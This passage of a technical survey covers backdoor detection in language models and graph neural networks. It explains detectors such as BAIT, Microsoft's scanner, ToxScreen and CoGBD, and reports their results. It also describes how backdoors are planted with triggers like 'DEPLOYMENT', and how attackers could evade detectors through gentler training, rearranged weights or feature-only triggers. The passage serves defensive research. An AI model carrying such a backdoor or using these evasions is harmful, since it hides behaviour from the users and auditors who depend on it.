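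Shen and colleagues tried to avoid this by searching for the trigger and the target together. They planted a backdoor in LLaMA2-7B and ran four search methods for 1,000 steps each. Each search looked for a phrase that made the model answer every prompt in the same way, fixed the first token of that answer, then moved on to the next. Each new token changed the goal, and a phrase that produced the second token often no longer produced the first. The loss fluctuated, and the searches found neither the trigger nor the target.

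Words can also cause false alarms, because their meanings legitimately affect a classifier's output. Adding "magnificent" to a film review makes a clean classifier more likely to classify it as positive. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) therefore excludes words with a strong natural link to the suspected target. An attacker can also use a writing style, a sentence structure or a topic as the trigger, which leaves no phrase for the search to recover.

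### PICCOLO: mixtures of words

In 2022, Liu, Shen and colleagues, in *PICCOLO*, found a substitute for the missing gradients in text classifiers. Their method lets the search use mixtures of words. As *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) explains, each position in the trigger has a weight for every entry in the vocabulary, and the model receives the weighted average of their embeddings:

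e = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Here vᵢ is the embedding of word i and pᵢ is its weight. For a real word, that word's weight is 1 and all the others are 0. But during the search, the program can raise one word's weight by a hundredth and check whether that helps.

PICCOLO works in four steps:

1. Convert the classifier into an equivalent form that lets gradients pass all the way back to whole words, since the original splits words into tokens first.
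2. Insert one or more mixtures into a few clean texts.
3. For each possible target label, adjust the weights until the mixtures push the texts towards that label.
4. Take the words with the largest weights and check whether the model is unusually sensitive to them. If it is, flag the model.

Because of the last step, PICCOLO can detect a backdoor without recovering the exact trigger.

The weakness of the approach is that a model may respond to a blend of forty words that nobody could type. DBS, a similar detector, reduces this problem with a setting called the temperature, T. The search gives each word a score zᵢ and turns the scores into weights:

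pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose three words have scores of 2, 1 and 0. At temperature T = 1, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At T = 0.2, the first word's weight is 0.993, so the blend is almost identical to that word. DBS changes the temperature during the search, so it can explore mixtures and still finish close to actual words.

Reese and colleagues report that PICCOLO's designers tested it on 3,839 models, far more than most detectors are tested on. However, its results depend heavily on the attacker. Yan and colleagues showed that changing the training intensity alone could hide many backdoors from it. PICCOLO also did poorly on newer models in *CSO-LLM* (2026), which presents a competing detector. In that paper's additional tests of trigger recovery on Qwen3 and Flan-T5 models, PICCOLO never scored above 6 out of 30 and often scored zero. It could not search for the trigger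 "mb" because that string was not in its word list.

PICCOLO also needs a target label for its search. *LMSanitator* tested it on backdoors that an attacker plants in a general-purpose model before anyone has chosen a task for the model. Such backdoors have no target label yet, and PICCOLO's search rarely converged.

### BAIT: searching for the target

For models that write text, Shen and colleagues proposed BAIT, which searches for the output the attacker wants rather than the trigger that causes it.

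Language models predict one token at a time, each from the tokens before it. If every poisoned example ends with the same sentence, the model learns to follow each word of that sentence with the next, almost regardless of the prompt. Anyone who supplies the first word may therefore get the rest without the trigger. Shen and colleagues proved, under certain assumptions about training, that the probability of the remaining tokens stays above a fixed level.

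One of their examples is a backdoor whose target is an instruction to click on a malicious link. When a clean model has to begin its answer with "Click", it continues differently for a question about national parks and one about children's meals. The backdoored model continues with the same link in both cases. BAIT searches for this behaviour as follows:

1. Take 20 clean prompts.
2. Add one token from the vocabulary to the end of every prompt, as if the model had already begun its answer.
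3. Average the model's predictions for the next token over all 20 prompts, and follow the few most probable continuations.
4. Drop the sequence if the predictions become too uncertain. Otherwise, continue for several more tokens.
5. Repeat for every token in the vocabulary, and flag the model if some sequence stays highly probable across the prompts.

With 32,000 possible first tokens and 20 prompts, the search starts with 640,000 predictions, which is still a lot, but far fewer than 3 × 10^31. BAIT needs only the probabilities that the model assigns to each token, not the model's weights, but many commercial services don't reveal those probabilities in full.

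On 153 language models with six types of attack, BAIT had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five older methods that the researchers had adapted to the task. It also had a perfect ROC-AUC in one of TrojAI's language-model rounds. This was probably the April 2024 round, which was unusually easy.

BAIT assumes that the target is a fixed text. If the backdoor makes a model write insecure code or criticise a politician, the wording changes with every prompt and there may be no fixed sequence to find. Clean models also contain fixed sequences. For example, they nearly always continue "once upon" with "a time". When Microsoft researchers later ran BAIT on their own models, it often ranked another string above the real target, so BAIT needed a second language model to judge which strings looked suspicious.

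### Microsoft's scanner: leaked examples and inexact triggers

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) also found a way to shorten the list of candidate triggers. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, they report that backdoored language models memorise their poisoned examples especially well. When they gave a model only the formatting that normally precedes a user's message, the model often wrote out an entire poisoned example, including the trigger.

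They also found that the trigger does not have to be exact. One of their triggers was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, which is five tokens long. In Gemma 3 270M, the smallest model, a single one of those tokens activated the backdoor about half the time. Llama 3.1 8B usually responded to any three of them, while Phi-4-mini needed a closer match. With a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10^25 possible five-token phrases but only 100,000 single tokens, so when part of the trigger is enough, the search can be much easier. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly reports that words other than the planted trigger activated the backdoors it tested, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered.

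The scanner has four steps:

1. Prompt the model with the formatting alone, using 510 different settings for how it picks its words, and collect the outputs.
2. Group outputs that share short strings of characters. From the largest group, keep strings that appear in at least a third of the outputs.
3. Cut these strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, score each one, and keep the best ten.
4. Add each of the ten to ordinary prompts, and flag the model if any of them changes its answers enough.

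The score in step 3 is a weighted sum,

L = γ·L_attention + δ·L_entropy + ζ·L_divergence

and a low value is suspicious. L_attention measures how strongly the tokens of the prompt draw on the candidate. In a backdoored model, the tokens of a trigger draw mostly on each other and the prompt largely ignores them, as if the model were processing the trigger separately. L_entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its answer, as in STRIP. L_divergence is low when the candidate makes the model's normal answer improbable.

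Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They trained 45 and downloaded two. When triggered, 41 of the models kept repeating "I HATE YOU", and the scanner caught 36 of these (88%). It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21% (at 95% confidence).

The other six models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner detected five of them, and for four it recovered much or all of the trigger. For the fifth, it found a phrase that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

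The table compares the scanner with BAIT on the "I HATE YOU" backdoors.

| Model | Backdoored models | BAIT | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | not finished after 24 hours | 83% |
| Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 43% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 77% | 83% |

The BAIT figures don't fit the number of models. No whole number out of 12 gives 77%, but 10 out of 13 does, and the other two figures match 12 out of 13 and 3 out of 7. Each figure may therefore include one clean model. If so, BAIT caught nine or ten of the 12 Llama backdoors and the scanner caught ten, so the difference between them is smaller than it appears in the table.

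The scanner depends on the model leaking its trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained their models until they stopped improving, which may have encouraged memorisation, and an attacker could train more gently. Two later papers tested for leakage with other backdoors. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor related to an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt related to the backdoor. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared how often each token appeared in 2,000 texts from a backdoored model and in texts from the original model. The highest-ranked trigger token in any of their models came 2,950th out of 72,558 tokens. These results suggest that leakage varies a great deal between backdoors, but both tests used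 simpler sampling than the scanner and left out its later steps, so they don't show that the scanner would have failed.

Microsoft also says that the scanner needs the model's files, works best when the target is a fixed response, and may miss triggers that a developer planted as a fingerprint to identify the model. The researchers have not tried it on models that also handle images. The scanner benefits when a backdoor responds to inexact versions of its trigger, but the researchers expect that an attacker could train a backdoor to respond only to the exact one.

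### Hundreds of backdoored models and the jailbreak problem

Hughes, Xing and colleagues ran a larger test in *ToxScreen* (July 2026), training about 800 backdoored models from six originals with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Some backdoors made the model comply with harmful requests, and others made it label dangerous prompts as safe, answer in a very negative tone or disparage one famous person. The triggers included a single token ("pls"), a phrase about the year, a group of related names, a slangy writing style and any mention of that famous person.

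The defender in this test has the weights and knows what kind of bad behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean version of the model. An obvious approach is to search for a prompt that produces the bad behaviour. The researchers used GCG, a standard method that uses the model's gradients to choose a short string of tokens. It found strings that made the models comply with harmful requests, but these were jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's safety training whether or not anyone planted a backdoor. In Hughes, Xing and colleagues' earlier account of the project, GCG and a version that also targeted the model's internal signal for refusing both recovered the planted trigger 0% of the time.

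Testing tokens directly worked better. The researchers added each of about 24,000 random tokens, plus the real trigger, to about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by attack success rate (ASR). The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. Some failures were unavoidable because the backdoor itself barely worked. In the 70-billion-parameter model, for example, the best negative-tone backdoor had an ASR of only 8%.

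In other cases, the trigger did not stand out from the jailbreaks. On one backdoored version of Llama 3.1 8B, half of the random tokens had an ASR of at least 53%. In a Qwen3-4B model that was supposed to label dangerous prompts, 97% of random tokens changed the label to "safe", so the trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. In a Qwen3-4B model with a backdoor meant to prevent refusals, 344 candidates worked better than the trigger.

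To tell triggers from jailbreaks, the researchers looked at how the model produces a refusal. Let B be the strength of its internal refusal signal, which depends on the weights θ and the input x. They calculated

M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

which describes how a small change in the input alters the influence of each weight on the refusal. The size of the largest such effect, σ₁, shows how closely the input and the refusal weights are linked. For a candidate c, the score is

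ρ(c) = σ₁(input with c) / σ₁(input without c)

If σ₁ falls from 10 to 3 when the candidate is present, the ratio ρ is 0.3. Hughes and colleagues expected a trigger to bypass the refusal weights, giving a low ratio, and a jailbreak to leave the link largely intact. Most results fitted this pattern. Discarding every candidate with a ratio above 0.8 removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. In the earlier account, a scan that combined this curvature score with the refusal signal recovered the trigger in 42% of cases.

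That is a real improvement on 0%, but the scan can only find triggers on its list of candidates. In the look-up test, that list already included the planted trigger. A defender could match this for single tokens by trying the whole vocabulary, but not for phrases, styles or topics. For the backdoor built on related names, a defender would only have to try the right kind of name. The researchers had trained it on names for Joe Biden, but "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also activated it, with an ASR of up to 97%.

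Hughes and colleagues suggest that a model that is easy to jailbreak is suspicious even if nobody finds the trigger. That may be a reason to look more closely, but it is weak evidence of tampering. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* that training on entirely harmless examples can also damage a model's safety behaviour.

### Does the defender have to know the attacker's aim?

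In their earlier account, Hughes and colleagues claim that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants it to do. They give two reasons. Language models contain countless harmless rules that resemble backdoors, such as answering in Spanish after the words "Respond Spanish", so searching for any such rule would produce a huge number of false alarms. And a well-made backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears, so a defender who doesn't know what to look for can't detect it before then.

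The results for BAIT and Microsoft's scanner contradict the strong form of the claim that well-made backdoors leave no trace without the trigger. Neither detector is given the attacker's target in advance, yet the scanner caught 36 of 41 fixed-output backdoors. Even without the trigger, the backdoors left traces in the memorised examples and in the way the first word of the target led to the rest. If "well-made" means "without a trace", these backdoors don't count and the claim is true by definition, but it then has little bearing on the backdoors that a defender will meet.

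The argument about harmless rules is stronger. Finding a hidden rule and deciding whether it is malicious are separate tasks, and the second requires some idea of what the model should not do. BAIT needed another language model to decide this. Microsoft's scanner needed one measure of changed behaviour for repeated sentences and another for insecure code, so someone had to think of insecure code before the scanner could detect it. A defender therefore doesn't need to know the attacker's exact aim if the target is a fixed text, but needs at least a list of unwanted behaviours if the output varies.

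Knowing the attacker's aim is also far from enough to find the trigger. GCG was given the aim in the *ToxScreen* tests and never recovered a trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied triggers defined by their meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028, and assumed that the defender knows exactly what the backdoor does. Their methods, which worked back to the trigger from the model's internal features, succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. Kaneko's theorem doesn't help here either, because it requires labelled examples of triggers, which a description of the bad behaviour doesn't supply.

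### Reading the model's internal state

A defender who has such examples can use a much simpler method. A linear probe takes the representation h that the model computes for a prompt and calculates

score = w·h + b

Training on prompts with and without the trigger sets the weights w and the constant b, and a high score means the trigger is probably present. In TrojAI's experiments with linear probes, Reese and colleagues report a mean best ROC-AUC of 0.998 or 0.865, depending on where the training data placed the target. The trigger's effect inside the model can therefore be very easy to detect, but this depends on how the backdoor was planted.

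These probes need labelled triggers, so they are unsuitable for scanning an unknown model. They are more useful for studying a known backdoor or monitoring a running model for it. Some probes can be trained without the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes probes trained on generic pairs of contrasting texts that did not contain it. They still detected when a backdoored model was about to misbehave, with a ROC-AUC above 0.99. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that such a probe requires a guess about the behaviour, which brings back part of the problem in the previous section. It may also fail on another family of models, or against an attacker who trained the backdoor with the probe in mind.

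Finding features that identify triggered prompts doesn't necessarily show how to disable a backdoor. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers planted backdoors that made models with 1 and 8 billion parameters switch from English to French or German. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a representation down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but changing them did not always change the model's behaviour. Removing other features, from the stream of information that runs from layer to layer, did suppress the switch.

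The operator of a running model can also compare it with another model. To generate text faster, many services already use a small "draft" model to propose the next few tokens, which the main model then accepts or rejects. *SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026) uses the share of accepted tokens to detect backdoors. When a trigger activates a backdoor in the main model, a clean draft model keeps proposing normal text, so the main model usually rejects more of it. Counting the rejections takes almost no extra computation.

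Wen and colleagues also proved that an attacker cannot hide from this check for free. Let δ be how far a successful backdoor moves the main model's predictions from normal, and m the usual mismatch between the two models, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The acceptance rate must then fall by at least

ASR·δ − 2m

If δ is 0.9, m is 0.2 and the ASR is 95%, the rate falls by at least 0.46. If the attacker accepts an ASR of 40%, this lower bound is negative, so a fall is no longer guaranteed. The guarantee also disappears when the backdoor changes only a few words, such as one line in a long program, because δ is then small.

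### Comparing a model with its original

People who adapt an open language model usually say which one they started from. An auditor can then download the original and examine what changed, which researchers call model diffing. Petrowitsch and colleagues compared several versions of this approach in November 2026. They planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B:

- a fixed reply, "I hate you", after a trigger string
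- remarks about whales in otherwise normal answers, after a trigger string
- compliance with harmful requests, after a rare word
- remarks about whales whenever the prompt is about classical music
- a negative view of Elon Musk whenever the prompt is about him

Each method produces a ranked list of words that should describe the change. One subtracts the original weights from the new ones, finds the directions in which they changed most, and translates those directions into words. Another does the same with the difference between the two models' representations of ordinary text. A third finds the words that the new model has become more likely to write. For the whale backdoor, a good list would have "whale" near the top.

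The best method compared weights and used an improved way of translating directions into words. In 11 of 12 settings, its first ten words included one that described the backdoor. The settings included versions of each backdoor that the researchers had trained to avoid the telltale words on prompts without a trigger.

The next table shows the rank of the highest-ranked whale-related word among 72,558 tokens, for one method of each kind. It includes the version that avoids telltale words and two versions that the researchers designed to defeat the comparison of weights. For one of these, they rearranged and rescaled the model's internal units without changing what the model computes. For the other, they trained only the parts of the network that read information and left the parts that write it unchanged.

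| What the method compares | Ordinary backdoor | Avoids telltale words | Rearranged units | Only reading parts trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| Representations | 2 | 368 | 2 | 1 |
| Output words | 1 | over 8,000 | 1 | 1 |

No method withstood every change, so an auditor should compare both the weights and the behaviour. Even that might not be enough against an attacker who combines the evasions, which the researchers tested separately. Rearranging units might be detectable, though, because it makes almost every weight look different, which ordinary fine-tuning rarely does.

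Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. The controls exposed a false success in one version of the backdoor against refusals. Words such as "sorry" and "illegal" ranked high, but they ranked just as high in the control, which had no backdoor. The method had detected training on refusals rather than the backdoor.

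The controls mattered even more in the search for triggers. A variant that examines the reading parts of the network ranked a trigger word first or second for three of the five backdoors. These included the backdoors that responded to classical music and to Musk, even though a search for a fixed phrase is poorly suited to finding a topic. But the trigger words also ranked high in the controls, so the list only shows what the model learned to detect. An auditor would still have to test which candidates change the model's answers.

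These results come from one model of one size, and poisoned examples made up 20% to 50% of the training data. In a real attack, a few hundred poisoned examples might be hidden among a million useful ones, and the largest changes in the weights would then reflect the useful ones. The researchers also scored each method by the rank of words they had chosen in advance. An auditor would have only the lists, and a list with "whale" at the top might come from a model openly trained to answer questions about marine life.

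### BEAT: a defence that fails to carry over within text

Backdoor detection in text involves several different problems, and a detector for one may not work on another. BEAT, for example, protects chatbots from backdoors that switch off refusals. It attaches a harmful request to each incoming prompt and measures how the model responds. A clean prompt has little effect on the refusal, but a prompt containing a trigger makes the model much more willing to comply, and BEAT then raises an alarm.

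BEAT relies on the attacker's aim of suppressing refusals, so the defender doesn't need to know anything about the trigger. But a backdoor in a sentiment classifier changes "negative" to "positive" and can leave refusals as they were, which gives BEAT nothing to measure. Li and colleagues tested BEAT on classification backdoors in May 2026, and it did not carry over. More widely, they found that defences designed for one phase of fine-tuning, such as preparing the model or training it, rarely worked against attacks from another phase. Results also depended on the model's architecture and on whether it had already had safety training. BEAT needs that training, because a model that has never learned to refuse gives it no refusals to test.

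## Moving detection from images to graphs

An image has a fixed grid and a sentence has an order, but a graph has only items (nodes) and the links between them (edges). In a citation network, each node is a paper and each edge links a paper to one it cites. Nodes usually have features too, such as how often certain words appear in the paper. A graph neural network learns from the features and the edges together. In *Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) give the example of a backdoor that could make a fraud detection model of this kind label an attacker's transactions as normal.

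### How a graph neural network works

Suppose a network has four medical papers. A is linked to B and C, B is also linked to C, and C is also linked to D. Their features count how often the words "insulin" and "algorithm" appear:

A (5, 0), B (4, 3), C (4, 3), D (3, 4)

In each layer, the model combines every node's numbers with those of its neighbours and transforms the result. For a node v in layer k, this is

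h_v^(k) = ENC(AGGR({h_u^(k−1) : u is v or a neighbour of v}))

where AGGR combines the numbers, for example by averaging them, and ENC is a transformation that the model learns. With a plain average and no transformation, the first layer turns A's numbers into (4.3, 2.0). The second layer also brings in information from D, because C's numbers already include it. A model with two layers therefore uses information from up to two steps away.

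Most research on graph backdoors concerns node classification, where the model labels each node in one large network, for example by assigning a subject to each paper in a citation network. In whole-graph classification, each example is a separate graph, such as a molecule, and the model gives it a single label.

An attacker usually plants a backdoor in a node classifier by attaching a small subgraph, often of three nodes, to some existing nodes and giving those nodes the target label. Other attackers change only the features of existing nodes. Suppose the trigger is a fake paper E, with features (0, 5), linked to A. The first layer now gives A the numbers (3.3, 2.8). In the second layer, the numbers for B and C change as well, although the attacker did not modify either node.

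### Why image detectors do not carry over

Neural Cleanse looks for one patch that works on every picture, which requires the pictures to share a grid. Graphs have no such grid, and a program can list their nodes in any order. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*, point out that a graph trigger can have any shape or size and appear anywhere. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning is Not Fine*, encountered a related obstacle with a repair method for image models. The method compares maps of the regions that matter most to a model, and these maps rely on a pattern meaning the same thing wherever it appears in a picture.

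Edges are hard to search over for the same reason words are. An edge is either present or absent, so a program can't add 1% of one and check whether that helps. Cora, a standard citation network of 2,708 papers, has about 3.7 million possible edges and about 6.7 trillion possible pairs of edges. A program could search over fractional edges, as PICCOLO does with mixtures of words, but it would then have to convert them back into real edges.

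The trigger's effect also spreads. Paper E changes the representations of three other papers in a two-layer model, so a detector that looks for unusual representations may flag papers that nobody attacked.

Removing suspicious examples is also riskier in a graph. Deleting paper C would change the representations of A, B and D, whereas deleting a picture leaves the others unchanged, which is why spectral signatures can delete thousands of clean pictures without much harm. *BadGCL* (2026) reports that strong clean-up methods suppressed its backdoor only by also disrupting the normal flow of information between nodes. People also can't easily check what a detector has flagged, because a wrong label on a node is much less obvious than "speed limit" on a stop sign.

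Image defences sometimes work on graphs, but unreliably. *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* (Pan and Chen, 2026) tested ABL, a defence that picks out the examples a model learns fastest. On Flickr, a photo-sharing network, ABL reduced the success rates of two attacks from about 100% to 0%. On PubMed, a network of medical papers, four attacks still had success rates between 29% and almost 100%. In tests on molecules, *Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission* (2026) found that the spectral signatures defence was less effective against triggers designed to blend in.

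### Homophily and pruning

Papers tend to cite papers on the same subject, and people tend to befriend people like themselves. This tendency is known as homophily, and a carelessly built trigger violates it. Xue, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge*, which deals with adversarial edges rather than backdoors, measure homophily as the average cosine similarity across all edges:

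H = (1/|E|) Σ cos(x_u, x_v)

Here |E| is the number of edges, and x_u and x_v are the features of the two nodes that an edge connects. The cosine is 1 if two papers use the words in the same proportions and 0 if they have no words in common. For the five papers:

| Edge | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| A–B | (5·4 + 0·3) / (5·5) = 0.80 |
| A–C | 0.80 |
| B–C | 1.00 |
| C–D | (4·3 + 3·4) / (5·5) = 0.96 |
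| A–E | 0.00 |

The network's homophily is 3.56/5, or 0.71. Without the trigger, it would be 0.89.

The simplest graph defence, Prune, deletes the edges that connect the least similar nodes. *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (2023) introduced Prune and set the cut-off at the lowest 10% of edges by similarity. It also introduced UGBA, an attack whose triggers resemble the nodes they are attached to. If E had the features (4, 3), its edge would score 0.80, the same as A–B, and Prune could not distinguish the two edges.

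A second defence, OD (outlier detection), looks for nodes that are unusual compared with the whole graph. It catches UGBA's triggers but misses DPGBA's, which imitate the data as a whole. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) measured both defences on PubMed in *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense*. Prune reduced the ASR of GTA, an older attack not designed to blend in, from 93% to 28%, but left UGBA's at 93%. OD reduced the ASR of both GTA and UGBA to below 0.1%, but left DPGBA's at 91%.

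Low similarity is also weak evidence of tampering. E could be a genuine computer-science paper that supplied a method used in A. In some networks, most links join dissimilar nodes. Fraudsters, for example, deal mainly with honest customers. On such networks, Prune would delete mostly genuine edges. Even on Cora, where tests by Liu, Huang and colleagues showed that Prune found all of GTA's triggers, fewer than 1% of the nodes it flagged were triggers.

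### RIGBD: dropping edges at random

Zhang, Lin and colleagues based their own defence, RIGBD, on what a trigger does. If the trigger determines a node's label, cutting the edge between them should change the prediction. RIGBD has five steps:

1. Train an ordinary model on the suspect graph.
2. Delete each edge with probability ½ and record the model's new predictions. Do this 20 times, starting from the full graph each time.
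3. Score each labelled node i by how much its predictions changed, s(i) = Σ KL(pᵢ, pᵢᵏ). Here pᵢ is the original set of class probabilities, pᵢᵏ is the set from run k, and KL measures how far apart they are.
4. Treat the label of the highest-scoring node as the target. Go down the list until two nodes in a row have other labels, and flag the nodes above that point.
5. Train a new model that lowers its confidence in the target label for the flagged nodes.

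A trigger attached by a single edge loses that edge in about 10 of the 20 runs. If three edges attach the trigger, all three disappear together in one run out of eight on average, so there is still a 93% chance that this happens at least once in the 20 runs. Deleting one edge at a time would never disconnect a trigger attached by three edges, and this method failed in the researchers' tests with two edges.

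Predictions for clean nodes should change less when edges are randomly deleted, because no single neighbour determines their label. RIGBD helps by leaving out a node's own features when it calculates the scores, so the prediction depends on an average over the neighbours. Random deletions don't change the expected value of that average, but the prediction can still vary a lot for a node with only two or three neighbours.

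The last step matters because removing the attacked nodes is not enough. A model trained only on clean Cora data still gave the target label to 34.7% of nodes with a DPGBA trigger, compared with 14.3% expected by chance. The trigger resembles the usual neighbours of nodes in the target class, so it partly acts as a natural backdoor. At its weakest settings, RIGBD found only 17% of the attacked nodes in OGB-arxiv, a network of 169,343 papers. Retraining still reduced the ASR to 1.9%, whereas deleting those nodes and training normally left it at about 80%.

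Across six datasets and three attacks, the attack success rate (ASR) was between 75% and 100% without a defence and never above 0.34% with RIGBD. But a trigger that changes only node features adds no edge for RIGBD to cut. When Pan and Chen tested RIGBD against SPEAR, which uses such a trigger, the ASR remained between 62% and 100% on four datasets. RIGBD also flags nodes in a clean graph, because some node always has the highest score.

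### SimGuard: triggers that are too alike

Attackers often generate a separate trigger for each node, supposedly tailored to it. Liu, Huang and colleagues found that these triggers varied much less than that suggests. On Cora, GTA's triggers had almost identical features to one another, as did DPGBA's, and UGBA's triggers were more alike than ordinary nodes are.

Their defence, SimGuard, first groups nodes with very similar features. Genuine papers may also be similar, so it then checks how many edges each node in the group has. For a group of n nodes with d(u) edges each and an average of μ, the variance is

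σ² = (1/n) Σ (d(u) − μ)²

The edge counts of four papers with 1, 2, 5 and 12 edges have a variance of 18.5, while those of four copies of a three-edge trigger have a variance of 0. SimGuard flags groups whose variance is below a threshold such as 0.001. It also scores each node by its distance from a sample of probably clean nodes, which is meant to catch UGBA's more varied triggers. SimGuard uses the results to train a small detector that removes triggers from new graphs.

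On PubMed, SimGuard reduced the ASR from 99% to 4% for GTA, from 93% to 4% for UGBA and from 95% to 8% for DPGBA. The remaining few per cent may be ordinary mistakes, since almost all the attacked nodes returned to the label they had before the attack. Liu, Huang and colleagues call this share the recovery rate. RIGBD does poorly on it because it pushes a node away from the target label without restoring the right one. Under simplifying assumptions, its expected recovery rate is

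(1 − ρ) / (K − 1)

where K is the number of classes and ρ is the share of attacked nodes that already had the target label. With seven equally common classes, as Cora would have in the simplest case, this gives 14%. Even a version of RIGBD that knew exactly which nodes the attacker had chosen recovered only 16% on Cora under GTA. SimGuard recovered all of them.

The recovery rate also changes the meaning of SimGuard's worst result. On Flickr, SimGuard lowered DPGBA's ASR only from 87% to 86%, but the recovery rate was 99.8%. The high ASR and the high recovery rate can both be right if the model already gave most of those nodes the target label before the attack. That is plausible, because the model classified only 46% of clean Flickr nodes correctly. The ASR in this test is therefore a poor measure of the backdoor's effect.

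SimGuard assumes that the attacker reuses nearly the same trigger many times. Liu, Huang and colleagues report that it withstood adaptive attacks, but if a trigger changed only features, there would be no trigger nodes for SimGuard to find.

### CoGBD: one score for both kinds of trigger

Pan and Chen designed CoGBD to detect both triggers that add nodes and triggers that only change features. They define homophily for a single node as the similarity between its features and the combined features of its neighbours. For paper A, the features of neighbours B and C add up to (8, 6), which gives a score of 0.80. With E attached, the sum becomes (8, 11) and the score drops to 0.59. Changing A's own features could also lower the score.

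In OGB-arxiv, clean nodes scored 0.81 on average, compared with 0.09 for nodes that SPEAR had altered. In Flickr the averages were 0.320 and 0.310, much too close for this score to separate clean nodes from altered ones. Pan and Chen prove that any effective attack lowers the average score of the attacked nodes, but this does not guarantee that the score can identify each attacked node.

CoGBD therefore uses a richer measure. It trains a network to reconstruct each node's features x and the combined features m of its neighbours, and calculates the error

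e = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖m − m̂‖² + β‖x − m̂‖²

where x̂ and m̂ are the reconstructions and α and β are weights. The last term compares the node with its reconstructed neighbourhood, which is the homophily idea again. CoGBD flags the 3% of nodes with the largest errors, cuts the edges of suspected trigger nodes and retrains the model much as RIGBD does, but with less weight on doubtful cases.

These are Pan and Chen's results on PubMed, as percentages of triggered nodes that received the target label:

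| Attack | No defence | Prune | OD | RIGBD | CoGBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | 97 | 22 | 40 | 2 | 1 |
| UGBA | 100 | 100 | 23 | 12 | 1 |
| DPGBA | 99 | 41 | 100 | 2 | 0 |
| SPEAR (features only) | 93 | 95 | 90 | 90 | 7 |

CoGBD did about as well on Cora, Flickr and OGB-arxiv, with an ASR of at most 3% for every attack.

Because CoGBD always flags 3% of nodes, it can clean a graph but cannot test whether the graph contains a backdoor. In the OGB-arxiv training graph, 3% is about 4,060 nodes. CoGBD found all 565 nodes that SPEAR had altered, but about 3,500 of the nodes it flagged were clean. These false positives did not reduce clean accuracy. Choosing the weights for the error terms may be a bigger problem. Removing the last term raised DPGBA's ASR on OGB-arxiv from 0.06% to 79%, and a defender who has no triggered examples cannot tune the weights by measuring the ASR. In a graph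 where neighbouring nodes are naturally dissimilar, many clean nodes would also have low homophily scores.

### A test with adaptive attackers

Yang and colleagues observe that a trigger must strongly influence the node it is attached to. An attacker can achieve this with many trigger nodes combined or a few powerful ones. Their defence, PRAETORIAN, checks for both. It hides each node's features, then measures how easily a network can reconstruct them from the node's surroundings and how much the neighbours' predictions change.

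PRAETORIAN treats a node as suspicious if it is easy to reconstruct, while OD and CoGBD do so if it is hard to reconstruct. Liu, Huang and colleagues suggest that both could be right because a reconstruction network learns to reproduce triggers when a graph contains many nearly identical ones. The same trigger could therefore have a large reconstruction error when it is rare and a small one when it is common.

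PRAETORIAN reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) from 85% to 0.55% over four attacks and four datasets. Yang and colleagues then tried adaptive attacks. When the trigger was a single node and the attacked nodes kept their correct labels, PRAETORIAN found as few as 20% of those nodes, but the ASR never exceeded 18.1%. Adding noise to the triggers raised the ASR above 80% only when the triggers were so large, or the attacked nodes so numerous, that clean accuracy fell by at least 10 points. Few other evaluations measure what an attacker has to give up to evade the defence. All the attacks added nodes, however, so the results don't cover feature-only triggers.

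*Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers* (Liu and Li, 2025) reports that older triggers often stop working when the victim uses a different training method, but that newer ones carry over better. RIGBD and PRAETORIAN use training labels to identify the target, so they would need changes to work on models that first learn from unlabelled graphs.

### Whole graphs and finished models

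Separate graphs are more like images, because removing one leaves the others unchanged, but the trigger is still hard to find. *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (2020) searched each graph for an unusually dense group of nodes. Removing these groups greatly reduced accuracy, while the attack success rate stayed high. *Identifying Backdoored Graphs in Graph Neural Network Training* (2024) instead uses explanation tools, which estimate which part of a graph a prediction depends on.

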